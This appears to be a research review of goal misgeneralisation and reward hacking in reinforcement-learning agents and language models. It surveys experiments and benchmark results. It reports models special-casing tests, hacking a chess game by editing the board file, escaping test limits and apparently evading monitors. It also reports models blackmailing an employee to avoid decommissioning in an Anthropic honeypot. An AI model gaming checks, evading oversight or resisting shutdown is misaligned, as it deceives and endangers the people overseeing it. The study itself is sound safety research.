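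The failure was partial, since the agent collected more shields than an agent trained on episodes of 200 steps, but fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Training had also given it some relevant evidence, because apples earned reward and shields never did. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which saw what happened after the monsters had gone, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

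In the other world, an agent earns 1 point for each tree it cuts down. There is room for ten trees, and when n are standing, the probability that a new one grows at each step is

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

with a minimum of one in a million. That is about 0.29 with nine trees standing and 0.09 with one. With none, the agent would wait a million steps on average. It therefore does best in the long run by leaving most of the trees alone.

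The agent learned continuously, with no separate test and no resets. At first it was so clumsy that the grid stayed full of trees, and any improvement in its cutting earned more reward. At that stage, the same improvements served both the goal of cutting as fast as possible and the goal of cutting sustainably. As the agent became more skilful, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to wait until about seven trees were standing before cutting.

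The agent may instead have had the right goal but not yet learned that felling the last trees would stop new ones growing. Its behaviour fits both descriptions, and the outcome is the same. As the agent became more capable, it reached a situation that its earlier experience had not covered. More training corrected the problem only because trees could still grow back. When the experimenters set the minimum probability of regrowth to zero, the trees died out permanently, which is the kind of mistake that retraining cannot fix.

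### How much variety is enough?

Several of these failures can be fixed simply by training the agent in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. When Langosco's team placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. Shah's team varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere.

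The original agent had trained on 100,000 levels with different enemies and obstacles, which taught it to get through unfamiliar levels but not to pursue the coin. Training has to vary the specific feature that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy. For the agent with the misleading partner, its builders suggested training with a wider range of partners.

The amount of variety needed also differs between tasks. In the corner maze, Langosco's team let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged it. The mouse improved, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Someone who had seen only the CoinRun result would have expected a small region to be enough.

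*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured the effect more systematically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. In the first maze, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests, with three keys and ten chests in most training levels, and ten keys and three chests in the test.

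In the corner maze and in keys and chests, ordinary training kept producing agents that pursued the proxy until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10 per cent of training. With the dish, about 1 per cent was enough. The agents that failed still did well on the usual levels, and they reached the corner or the dish efficiently on the distinguishing levels.

Longer training helped a little. With the dish and a share of 0.1 per cent, agents trained beyond the usual 200 million steps gradually stopped pursuing the proxy. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training worked less well than 200 million steps with most of the alternative methods.

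These alternatives follow the idea behind Theorem 2 by training the agent on the levels where it has the most regret, meaning those where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. One method stores these levels and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL did best when the experimenters gave it the exact regret, which they could calculate because the mazes were small. It then largely avoided the proxy in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

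In most real tasks nobody can calculate the best possible score, so the method has to estimate it. The experimenters also tested the method using the agent's highest score so far on each level as the estimate. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has only ever opened one, because it keeps collecting keys. Its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, but its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, so the method discards a level that would have corrected the agent. On the keys and chests task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

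The results also depended on which levels the method could produce. When ACCEL's changes could move the cheese, it prevented the failure even with an original share of zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested agents on 122 cheese positions in a single corner maze, and some that did well overall still failed at particular positions.

Choosing levels for low scores instead of high regret failed, as the theory suggests. The mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the mazes the adversary stored, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary corner mazes. The agents trained this way did badly everywhere.

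Regret-based training took roughly twice as long on the same hardware, which is manageable for a simulated mouse in a maze. For real tasks, designers must also decide what the simulator should vary. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate every relevant kind of variety, since designers often fail to do so even when collecting photographs for an image classifier.

### Forecasting the learned goal

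If developers could predict which proxy an agent would learn, they would know what to vary. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this from an agent's training history. They trained 298 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some trained on one object and others on two in succession, and many trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Each agent then played 100 test episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes that no agent had trained to find.

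An agent trained to find red crosses has no instructions about blue rings and green diamonds, so it might choose between them erratically. To check this, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, as chess ratings do for players, with

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If object A scores 200 points more than object B, the agent should choose A about 76 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Among the held-out pairs that were not near-ties, the scores identified the object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of cases. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences about objects they had never had to compare in training. This result does not show that anyone could have predicted those preferences from the agents' training.

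For forecasting, Brown and Young built a separate model. It assumes that an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and that training on an object raises its value until it reaches a target. For training to completion with no second object in the maze, the rule for each feature amounts to

new value = old value + s × (target − object's current value)

where s is the share of the increase that goes to that feature. The shares come from fitting the model to the agents' choices, and they differ because a network picks up some features more readily than others. For a red cross, about 0.67 goes to the shape and 0.33 to the colour. For a red diamond, the shape gets only 0.44 and the colour 0.56.

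If we set the target to 1 and start every feature at zero, the fitted model gives these values:

| Feature | Trained on red cross | Trained on red diamond | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.67 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Diamond | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The small negative values arise because training on one feature can slightly lower the value of another. In the last column, the agent already values red when it starts training on red crosses. It values a red cross at 0.42, so training has to add only 0.58. The cross shape therefore ends up with much less value than it would have had in an agent with no earlier training. The diamond keeps nearly all its value.

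The real agents behaved the same way. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more than before and never came to value crosses strongly. Another trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses, which share neither colour nor shape, and it still valued both blue objects and diamonds afterwards. The new training added a goal without removing the old one, because the later mazes contained no blue objects or diamonds and the agent lost no reward by valuing them. When developers retrain a system on new tasks, an old proxy may survive in the same way if those tasks never test it.

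Given only the training history, the model correctly predicted the more popular object in 88 per cent of clear cases, or 79 per cent excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Its average error was only about 1 per cent higher for agents left out of the fitting. A version given only the last stage of training scored 77 and 72 per cent on the same two measures. A version given all the stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model, so order mattered less overall than the red diamond example might suggest.

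### Colour or shape?

Langosco's maze agent followed colour when it had to choose between colour and shape, whereas Brown and Young's agents on average followed shape. Both teams used convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, and earlier research had found that such networks tend to classify objects by shape.

Results varied a good deal around the averages. Brown and Young's agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things, but the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Of all the features, crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. Langosco's team tested only one combination, training an agent on a yellow line and then giving it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and used different graphics and a different network. A thin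 line may have been harder to pick out than a patch of yellow, though neither experiment tested this.

A general rule such as "networks prefer colour" or "networks prefer shape" is therefore a poor guide to which proxy an agent will learn. The encoding of the agent's observations also matters. In the mazes with a dish, Abdel Sadek's team repeated the dish's position in six layers of the agent's input and gave the cheese only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When they gave the dish one layer as well, even ordinary training resisted the proxy fairly well when only a small share of levels distinguished the dish from the cheese. The 1 per cent threshold for the dish is therefore partly a result of how they encoded the maze.

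Prediction worked much better once Brown and Young had measured how readily their kind of network learned each feature. But they had built the mazes and knew that only ten features mattered. They also used one network design and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Nobody has a complete list of the features that a system learning from the open world might pick up, so developers would have to find candidate features before they could measure how readily a network learns them.

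### Correlations chosen by the experimenters

In most of these studies, the experimenters chose a correlation between a proxy and the intended goal and kept it intact throughout training. The experiments show that networks learn such proxies and pursue them competently, and that suitable training levels can prevent this. They can't show how often ordinary training contains such a correlation, because the experimenters put it there deliberately.

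In these small worlds, agents usually dropped a proxy that failed in a tenth of training levels and kept one that never failed. A feature that varies often in training is therefore less likely to cause misgeneralisation than one that hardly varies. Real training data are much more varied than mazes, which should break many accidental correlations, but some features of the world will stay the same throughout training.

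Correlations of this kind also arise by accident. Shah and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and a pneumonia classifier that relied partly on which hospital had taken the X-ray. These systems label images and don't act in a world. We also know about them because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate a failure rate either.

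Shah and colleagues suggest estimating how often goal misgeneralisation occurs by listing features that stayed fixed during training, changing them one at a time, and measuring what fraction of the changes lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal. They would also like to know whether that fraction rises or falls as models get larger.

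## Experiments with language models

In 2022 Shah and colleagues showed DeepMind's language model Gopher ten examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before it answered.

Gopher picked up this habit from its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In later experiments, researchers train the model and test whether the learned behaviour extends to the same task with one detail changed, to other tasks, or to the model's conduct in general. Bad behaviour after training can be hard to interpret. A model that cheats on a new task may be pursuing a proxy goal, seeking reward, playing a worse character than before, or repeating a habit triggered by some feature of the prompt. These explanations lead to different predictions about what the model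 will do next, so an experiment is much more useful if it can distinguish between them.

### When the right answer is always A

If the right answer in a maths test is always option A, a pupil can get full marks by doing the sums or by ticking A. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school word problems into four-option questions, with wrong options that reflected common mistakes. They trained some language models with the correct answer in a random position and others with it always at A. The models earned reward for choosing the correct letter and for using the required format. Every reward was accurate, so a developer who checked the answers one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

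The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, got about 67 per cent right after training on shuffled options, and chose A about a third of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it got 26 per cent right and chose A 99 per cent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B got 82 per cent right after training on shuffled options. After training with the answer always at A, it got 31 per cent right and chose A 94 per cent of the time.

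A little arithmetic shows how much of this the position rule explains. Suppose a model correctly solves a share h of the problems and picks A on the rest, and each position holds a quarter of the correct answers. Then

accuracy = h + (1 − h)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75h

share of A answers = (1 − h) + h/4 = 1 − 0.75h

With h at 0.08, these come to 31 and 94 per cent, which match Llama's figures. Its results look like those of a model that still solves about one problem in twelve and answers A on the rest.

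The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and rarely used the shortcut, although they trained on the same rewards. The order of training may have made the other models more likely to learn it. The models first learned to give only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. A position rule is useful when a model has to answer before it can write anything out. By the time the models could reason first, they may already have been getting every question right with the rule, in which case dropping it would not have increased their reward.

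The models could still do at least some of the maths. When asked how much more juice box C cost than juice box B, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that the difference was 2 dollars, which was option D, but then chose A. Another AI model judged that 66 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's answers had correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice. A stricter check, which looked only at the final number in the reasoning, put the figure at 19 per cent. The true figure is uncertain, but on either measure this hardly ever happened in the version trained on shuffled options.

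This counts as goal misgeneralisation under the definition used by Shah's team, at least for models that would recover with a little more training. But "choose A" is a very limited goal. The CoinRun agent used its jumping skill to reach the end of the level, whereas Qwen2.5-3B did the arithmetic and then chose A without using the result. That looks more like a habit attached to the final step. Letting a model arrange the options itself could test this. If it put its preferred answer at A, or moved the options around so that it could choose A, the preference for A would be affecting more than the final step. Reward-seeking is also possible, since a reward-seeking model that had noticed the pattern would choose A too. Such a model should go back to relying on the arithmetic if told that the options were now shuffled, while a habit would probably continue.

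The models trained on A answers also favoured A outside maths. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, these Qwen2.5-1.5B models chose A 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 per cent for those trained on shuffled options. The researchers also asked for help choosing a career, where option A was earning money by killing people and option B was earning it through honest work. The original model chose killing in 4 per cent of 50 attempts, and the one trained on A answers chose it in 84 per cent.

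When the researchers swapped the two options, the same model chose killing in none of 50 attempts, so the position explained the whole change. Without the swap, a reader might have concluded that maths training had given the model a murderous character. This was a single question, and most of the larger models hardly reacted to it, but swapping the options is an easy test that researchers could apply to other alarming answers.

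Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for 200 more steps on shuffled options. Some recovered almost completely. Others answered maths problems properly again but still favoured A on other subjects. When killing was option A, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose it 70 per cent of the time. A developer who tested only maths after retraining would have missed this remaining bias. Brown and Young's maze agents had similarly kept an old preference when their later training never tested it.

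### Honest code with suspicious reasoning

In the maths experiment, two policies fit the training data. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found that a model can learn to cheat even when every training example ends in an honest solution and the model is then tested on the same kind of problem. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the program should return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expects 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. An honest program fails this test, but a program can pass it by treating those numbers as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

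The researchers first encouraged hacks with a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. The model hacked 28 per cent of the time. The researchers had it attempt each problem ten times, kept only the honest solutions, and read many of them by hand to catch hacks that an automatic judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They then trained the model to produce the same honest solutions without the system prompt.

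After this training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The difference probably lies in the reasoning before the code, which the model wrote when instructed to pass the tests. This reasoning mentioned test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 per cent. In the smallest-number problem, the reasoning raised the option of "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", but the model then wrote the correct program. Training on this example makes the correct program more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to reason about workarounds when nobody has asked for one.

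Which effect is stronger seems to depend on how much the model hacked to begin with. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples, GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates, hacked less. In every model, though, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. This result also counts against subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that have no visible connection with the trait. The researchers reasoned that a largely subliminal effect would not carry over to a different base model. Some of the effect in GPT-4o-mini may still be subliminal, since it was strongest there.

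Alex Turner, who supervised the work, saw the result as support for his view that training strengthens whatever thoughts led to a rewarded action. Others in the discussion of the post were less sure that it supported so broad a claim. The model was trained to reproduce text that included the reasoning, so it isn't very surprising that it produced more reasoning of that kind. It is a separate claim that training also strengthens thoughts a model doesn't write down. Several people suggested training on the code alone, which Azarbal agreed would be informative. If hacking still rose, something in the honest programs would have to be causing it. If it didn't, the written reasoning would be the likely cause of the original increase.

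The post distinguishes the result from goal misgeneralisation because the training problems did not leave the right behaviour ambiguous compared with the test problems. A habit of thinking about the tests fits the evidence best. This habit could develop into reward-seeking, since a reward-seeker would also think about what the tests demand. To separate the two, an experimenter could tell the model that nobody will run the tests. A reward-seeker would then have no reason to special-case anything, but a model with the habit might still do so. The researchers say their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The result is more of a warning that even careful checking of final answers may not be enough.

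### Training as a choice between policies

A language model comes to reinforcement learning with many behaviours already available, so training may mainly change which of them appears. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, work out what would happen if training did nothing else. They treat the model as a mixture of N fixed policies:

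π(y | x) = w₁·π₁(y | x) + … + w_N·π_N(y | x)

Given a prompt x, the model in effect picks policy i with probability w_i and answers as that policy would. Each weight comes from a score η_i, with w_i proportional to e^(η_i), and training adjusts the scores to raise the average reward. Working out the gradient gives

rate of change of η_i = w_i × (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the average reward of policy i on the training tasks and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. A policy that does better than the mixture gains, and one that does worse loses. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that falls short of the highest reward eventually goes to zero.

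They also prove that when two policies are equally good, the one that starts with more weight gains faster, because w_i appears in the formula. Suppose three policies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first earns no reward while the other two earn 1. The mixture's average reward is 0.5, so the scores change at rates of −0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. After one step of size 1, the weights are about 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23. Both good policies have gained weight, but the ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to about 1.58, and it keeps rising.

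If the intended policy and a proxy policy both earn the maximum reward in training, training widens whatever lead one of them had at the start. It therefore favours whichever behaviour pretraining has made more natural for the model. But if a flawed reward scores a cheating policy higher than the honest one, the honest policy eventually loses all its weight, however large its initial lead. These results assume that the policies themselves never change and that the model tries each of them, and neither is guaranteed in a real network.

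To see whether a real model could behave like this, the researchers trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on two policies, which they named Alice and Bob. They labelled easy science questions either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. The training data contained equal numbers of answers from each policy, and every answer began with the policy's name. The trained model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

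The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, not on the name used. The model came to answer as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65, while its accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob and refused to answer under label A.

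Accuracy didn't double as Alice's share went from half to nearly all, though we might have expected it to. This is because the researchers measured accuracy with the model always giving its most probable answer, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture. In a preliminary run with ordinary random sampling, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

The pattern held for larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters. It also held when the two kinds of task were different sets of exam questions instead of one set with two labels. It mostly held when one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, although that model occasionally answered correctly when it was supposed to refuse.

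A bigger version had six labels and 20 policies, each answering under three labels and refusing under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60 per cent on those labels and dropped to zero on the rest, so the training removed good behaviour that the model had sometimes shown under the other labels. Developers usually hope that training on some kinds of task will improve a model on others, or at worst make no difference.

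Another version of the experiment is relevant to the argument that developers can rely on continued retraining when the stakes are low. Questions were labelled with years, and the three policies answered those labelled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. Training on questions labelled 2025 moved it to the 2025 policy in 81 per cent of cases, and further training on questions labelled 2026 moved it to the 2026 policy in 96 per cent. Each round corrected the model's behaviour on the latest year, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Developers in this position would always be correcting failures after they appeared, which they could accept in a low-stakes setting.

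The zero for 2027 is less impressive than it sounds, however, because all three policies refused questions from that year, so the model had no better policy available. The researchers acknowledge that they built the failure in, and they present the work as proof that such failures can exist. It is unknown how often ordinary training leaves a model with policies like Alice and Bob.

Barzdukas and colleagues designed these experiments so that the failures would be habits tied to a context. They had in mind that a schemer might behave the same way, but they stress that the models need not plan or intend anything. An experimenter could tell such a habit from scheming by changing the trigger. A model that has tied a refusal to the words "Distribution: B" should stop refusing when those words are removed, whereas a schemer would look for other signs that training was over.

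### When cheating earns more

An honest policy could earn full reward in the maths and Alice-and-Bob experiments, but real rewards often have loopholes that let a cheating policy do better. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained models on maths and coding tasks with such loopholes until each model scored higher than one trained on a clean version of the same task. One loophole was a hint in the prompt that the model could copy. Qwen2.5-3B failed when the researchers removed this hint or replaced it with a wrong one.

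The paper uses this kind of change to define a hack as an answer that earns the flawed reward but would fail with the loophole closed. The test distinguishes copying from solving very well, even when the model's written reasoning looks respectable. It is less good at distinguishing motives, because a reward-seeker and a model with a simple habit of copying would both copy the hint. The wrong hint helps a little, because a capable reward-seeker that had reason to doubt a hint would check it. A model that copies a plainly wrong hint is therefore probably acting out of habit.

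In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned in many other ways, which they called emergent misalignment. The best-known case is models trained on insecure code, and the persona account explains their misalignment as a change of character. If rewarding a narrow fault usually had this effect, a single faulty test suite that let a model cheat could make it misaligned well beyond coding.

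A more recent experiment found much less spread. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for hacking on coding tasks. They measured its hack rate on coding problems whose tests no honest solution can pass. On one set of these, the rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent. It rose only slightly on another set of coding problems and on written tasks unrelated to code. That looks more like a habit tied to one kind of task than a general wish for reward or a new character.

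But a reward-seeker would also hack most where it expected hacking to work. It might avoid hacking the written tasks because it saw no loophole, or because it thought somebody was watching. An experimenter could point out a loophole in a written task and see whether the hack rate jumped. If it did, the model would have been seeking reward all along, and the earlier rate would have been low because the model hadn't seen a loophole.

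The same experiment also tested whether character training, which teaches a model a set of values, can protect it from a bad reward. Models with this training still learned to hack on coding tasks when reinforcement learning rewarded hacking. On the written tasks, they hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same reinforcement learning. The researchers also mixed questions about the model's constitution, a written statement of its values, into about a quarter of each training step, but this did not reduce hacking on the impossible coding problems.

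So the values had little effect in situations where the flawed reward applied, but some effect elsewhere. We would expect this from the mixture of policies, at least where cheating earns more reward. In other situations, nothing trains the model to act against the values, so they continue to influence what it does.

Three AI monitors checked the models' work for hacks. On one of the two sets of coding problems, all three caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of gpt-oss-20b's. The character-trained models seemed to hack on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. Perhaps they had learned to avoid being caught. Another possibility is that character training makes a model less likely to cheat blatantly, so more of its remaining hacks are subtle or doubtful cases that monitors tend to miss. Telling the model whether a monitor is present would help to distinguish these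 explanations, since only a model that has learned to avoid detection has a reason to change its behaviour.

### Good lessons that spread

If bad behaviour learned on a narrow task can spread to a model's wider conduct, good behaviour might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They started with honeypots, fictional dilemmas that tempt a model to misbehave, in which some earlier Claude models had behaved very badly. In one, the model works as an email agent for an organisation, learns that an employee named Kyle is about to decommission it, and finds messages showing that Kyle is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Other honeypots gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

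Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the bad behaviour. Training might have accidentally rewarded it, either in the part meant to make the model helpful and harmless or in the part meant to make it capable. Or training might never have covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now favour the third explanation. Nearly all the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models was chat with a user, whereas the dilemmas let the model act through software tools. Further reinforcement learning also improved the behaviour, which it shouldn't have done if reward had been the cause.

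On this explanation, the model behaved well in ordinary chat, but in other contexts it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction. Two findings support this. A version of Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. And when the researchers added descriptions of software tools to the harmlessness training, the model improved faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

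The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar temptations in which the assistant behaves well. This worked surprisingly badly. Other training data did much better, as the average rates of misbehaviour on the three honeypots show:

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots where the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
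| Similar honeypots where it also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

The assistant resists the temptation in all the honeypot examples, so the drop from 15 to 3 per cent must come from something other than the action. To get the better examples, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction to think carefully about openness and established rules, then deleted the instruction before training. Azarbal's team used the same method to spread hacking, but here it served a good purpose. In both cases the model learned the reasoning that an instruction had produced, and kept producing it without the instruction.

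The advice data are the most interesting because they look so different from the test. A user describes a dilemma, and the assistant, which has no tools and faces no temptation itself, helps them think it through. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

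Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. The improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but that round used tasks designed to make the model harmless, so it didn't test whether the improvement would last under a reward that favoured cheating. The researchers do not expect their methods to prevent hacking in that case, and the results with gpt-oss-20b suggest that they are right.

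The effect of training on advice spread to the model's actions, which makes a change of character more plausible than a narrow habit. Training directly on honeypots seems very much to have produced a narrow habit. It improved scores on the honeypots but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did better. A developer who relied on the honeypots would therefore have lost a warning sign without removing the problem.

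Even so, models trained on the constitution gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", as if they had learned what Claude was supposed to believe without fully adopting it as their own view. More tests with other names, unfamiliar tools and none of the constitution's vocabulary would show how much of the improvement depends on the name "Claude".

A model could also behave well because it recognises a test, as a schemer or influence-seeker would. Kutasov and colleagues used models that finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it, but they might still have noticed that the situation was artificial. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out situations in which their models would do serious harm.

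Other evidence also suggests that good behaviour learned in training can generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safeguards. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on a model and refined them against public benchmarks. Although this risked producing models that were good only at those benchmarks, the best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark that the agents had not used and in long simulated conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Ways to measure all ten faults already existed, so the result is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has thought to look for.

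Anthropic's own researchers are still not confident in alignment training. In December 2026, seven months after the work on advice and stories, Jack Lindsey (2026) of the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

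The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most direct training generalised badly, and they needed many attempts to find data that did better. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, and had little systematic evidence about how the methods would scale. They also warned that companies were rapidly adding new kinds of reinforcement learning to make models more capable, and that older harmlessness training might not keep up. Their experiments show that well-chosen training can generalise widely, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that much of the training done in practice still doesn't.

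It may also be getting harder to tell which kind of lesson a model has learned. Reading a model's reasoning was useful in most of these experiments, but it can mislead, as it did with the models that did the sums correctly and then ticked A. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Two models with different motives may then give the same answer and write nothing that reveals the difference. This is one reason the team is putting more effort into methods that inspect a network's internal activity directly.

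## How released AI models behave under test and in use

Released AI models are better evidence than maze experiments of how often learned agents go wrong in practice, because nobody deliberately built a proxy into them and their training was far more varied. But nearly all the measurements are of reward hacking, which evaluators usually call cheating. An evaluator can see that a model passed a check without doing the task. To identify goal misgeneralisation, the evaluator would also have to know that the training feedback was correct, which outsiders rarely know.

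### The 2025 baseline

METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, searched models' written reasoning for signs of cheating on its tests. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes the cheating to misalignment, because the models were aware that users did not want it and did it anyway. METR also ran an AI agent on a few real software tasks, and the code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. This gap need not involve cheating, but it shows that test scores can greatly overstate how much of the code a programmer would accept.

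Some tests from that period found very high rates of cheating. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports a one-week project that repeated part of METR's work with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction that said more about the situation reduced the number of runs with cheating to three. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. o3 hacked the game in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

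Ten runs is a very small sample, and there was no honest way to win the chess game. Figures like these show what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly, which may be uncommon in everyday work.

### Rates in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it reaches its goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, without going outside set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives cheating rates for five models, each with 475 runs, ranging from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models searched the web for answers, got round the limits of their test environment, or attacked systems that were not the target.

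With 475 runs, chance alone can move a rate by about 3 percentage points either way. That could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models (14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent), but probably not the gap between the highest and lowest of the five models.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security firm Dreadnode, reports higher figures. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of attempts on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so 37.1 per cent of passes involved cheating. Those passes make up about 15 per cent of all attempts, which is close to AISI's range. Much of the apparent disagreement between such studies can come from their use of different denominators.

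The choice of tasks matters too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Reward-hacking rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

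| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

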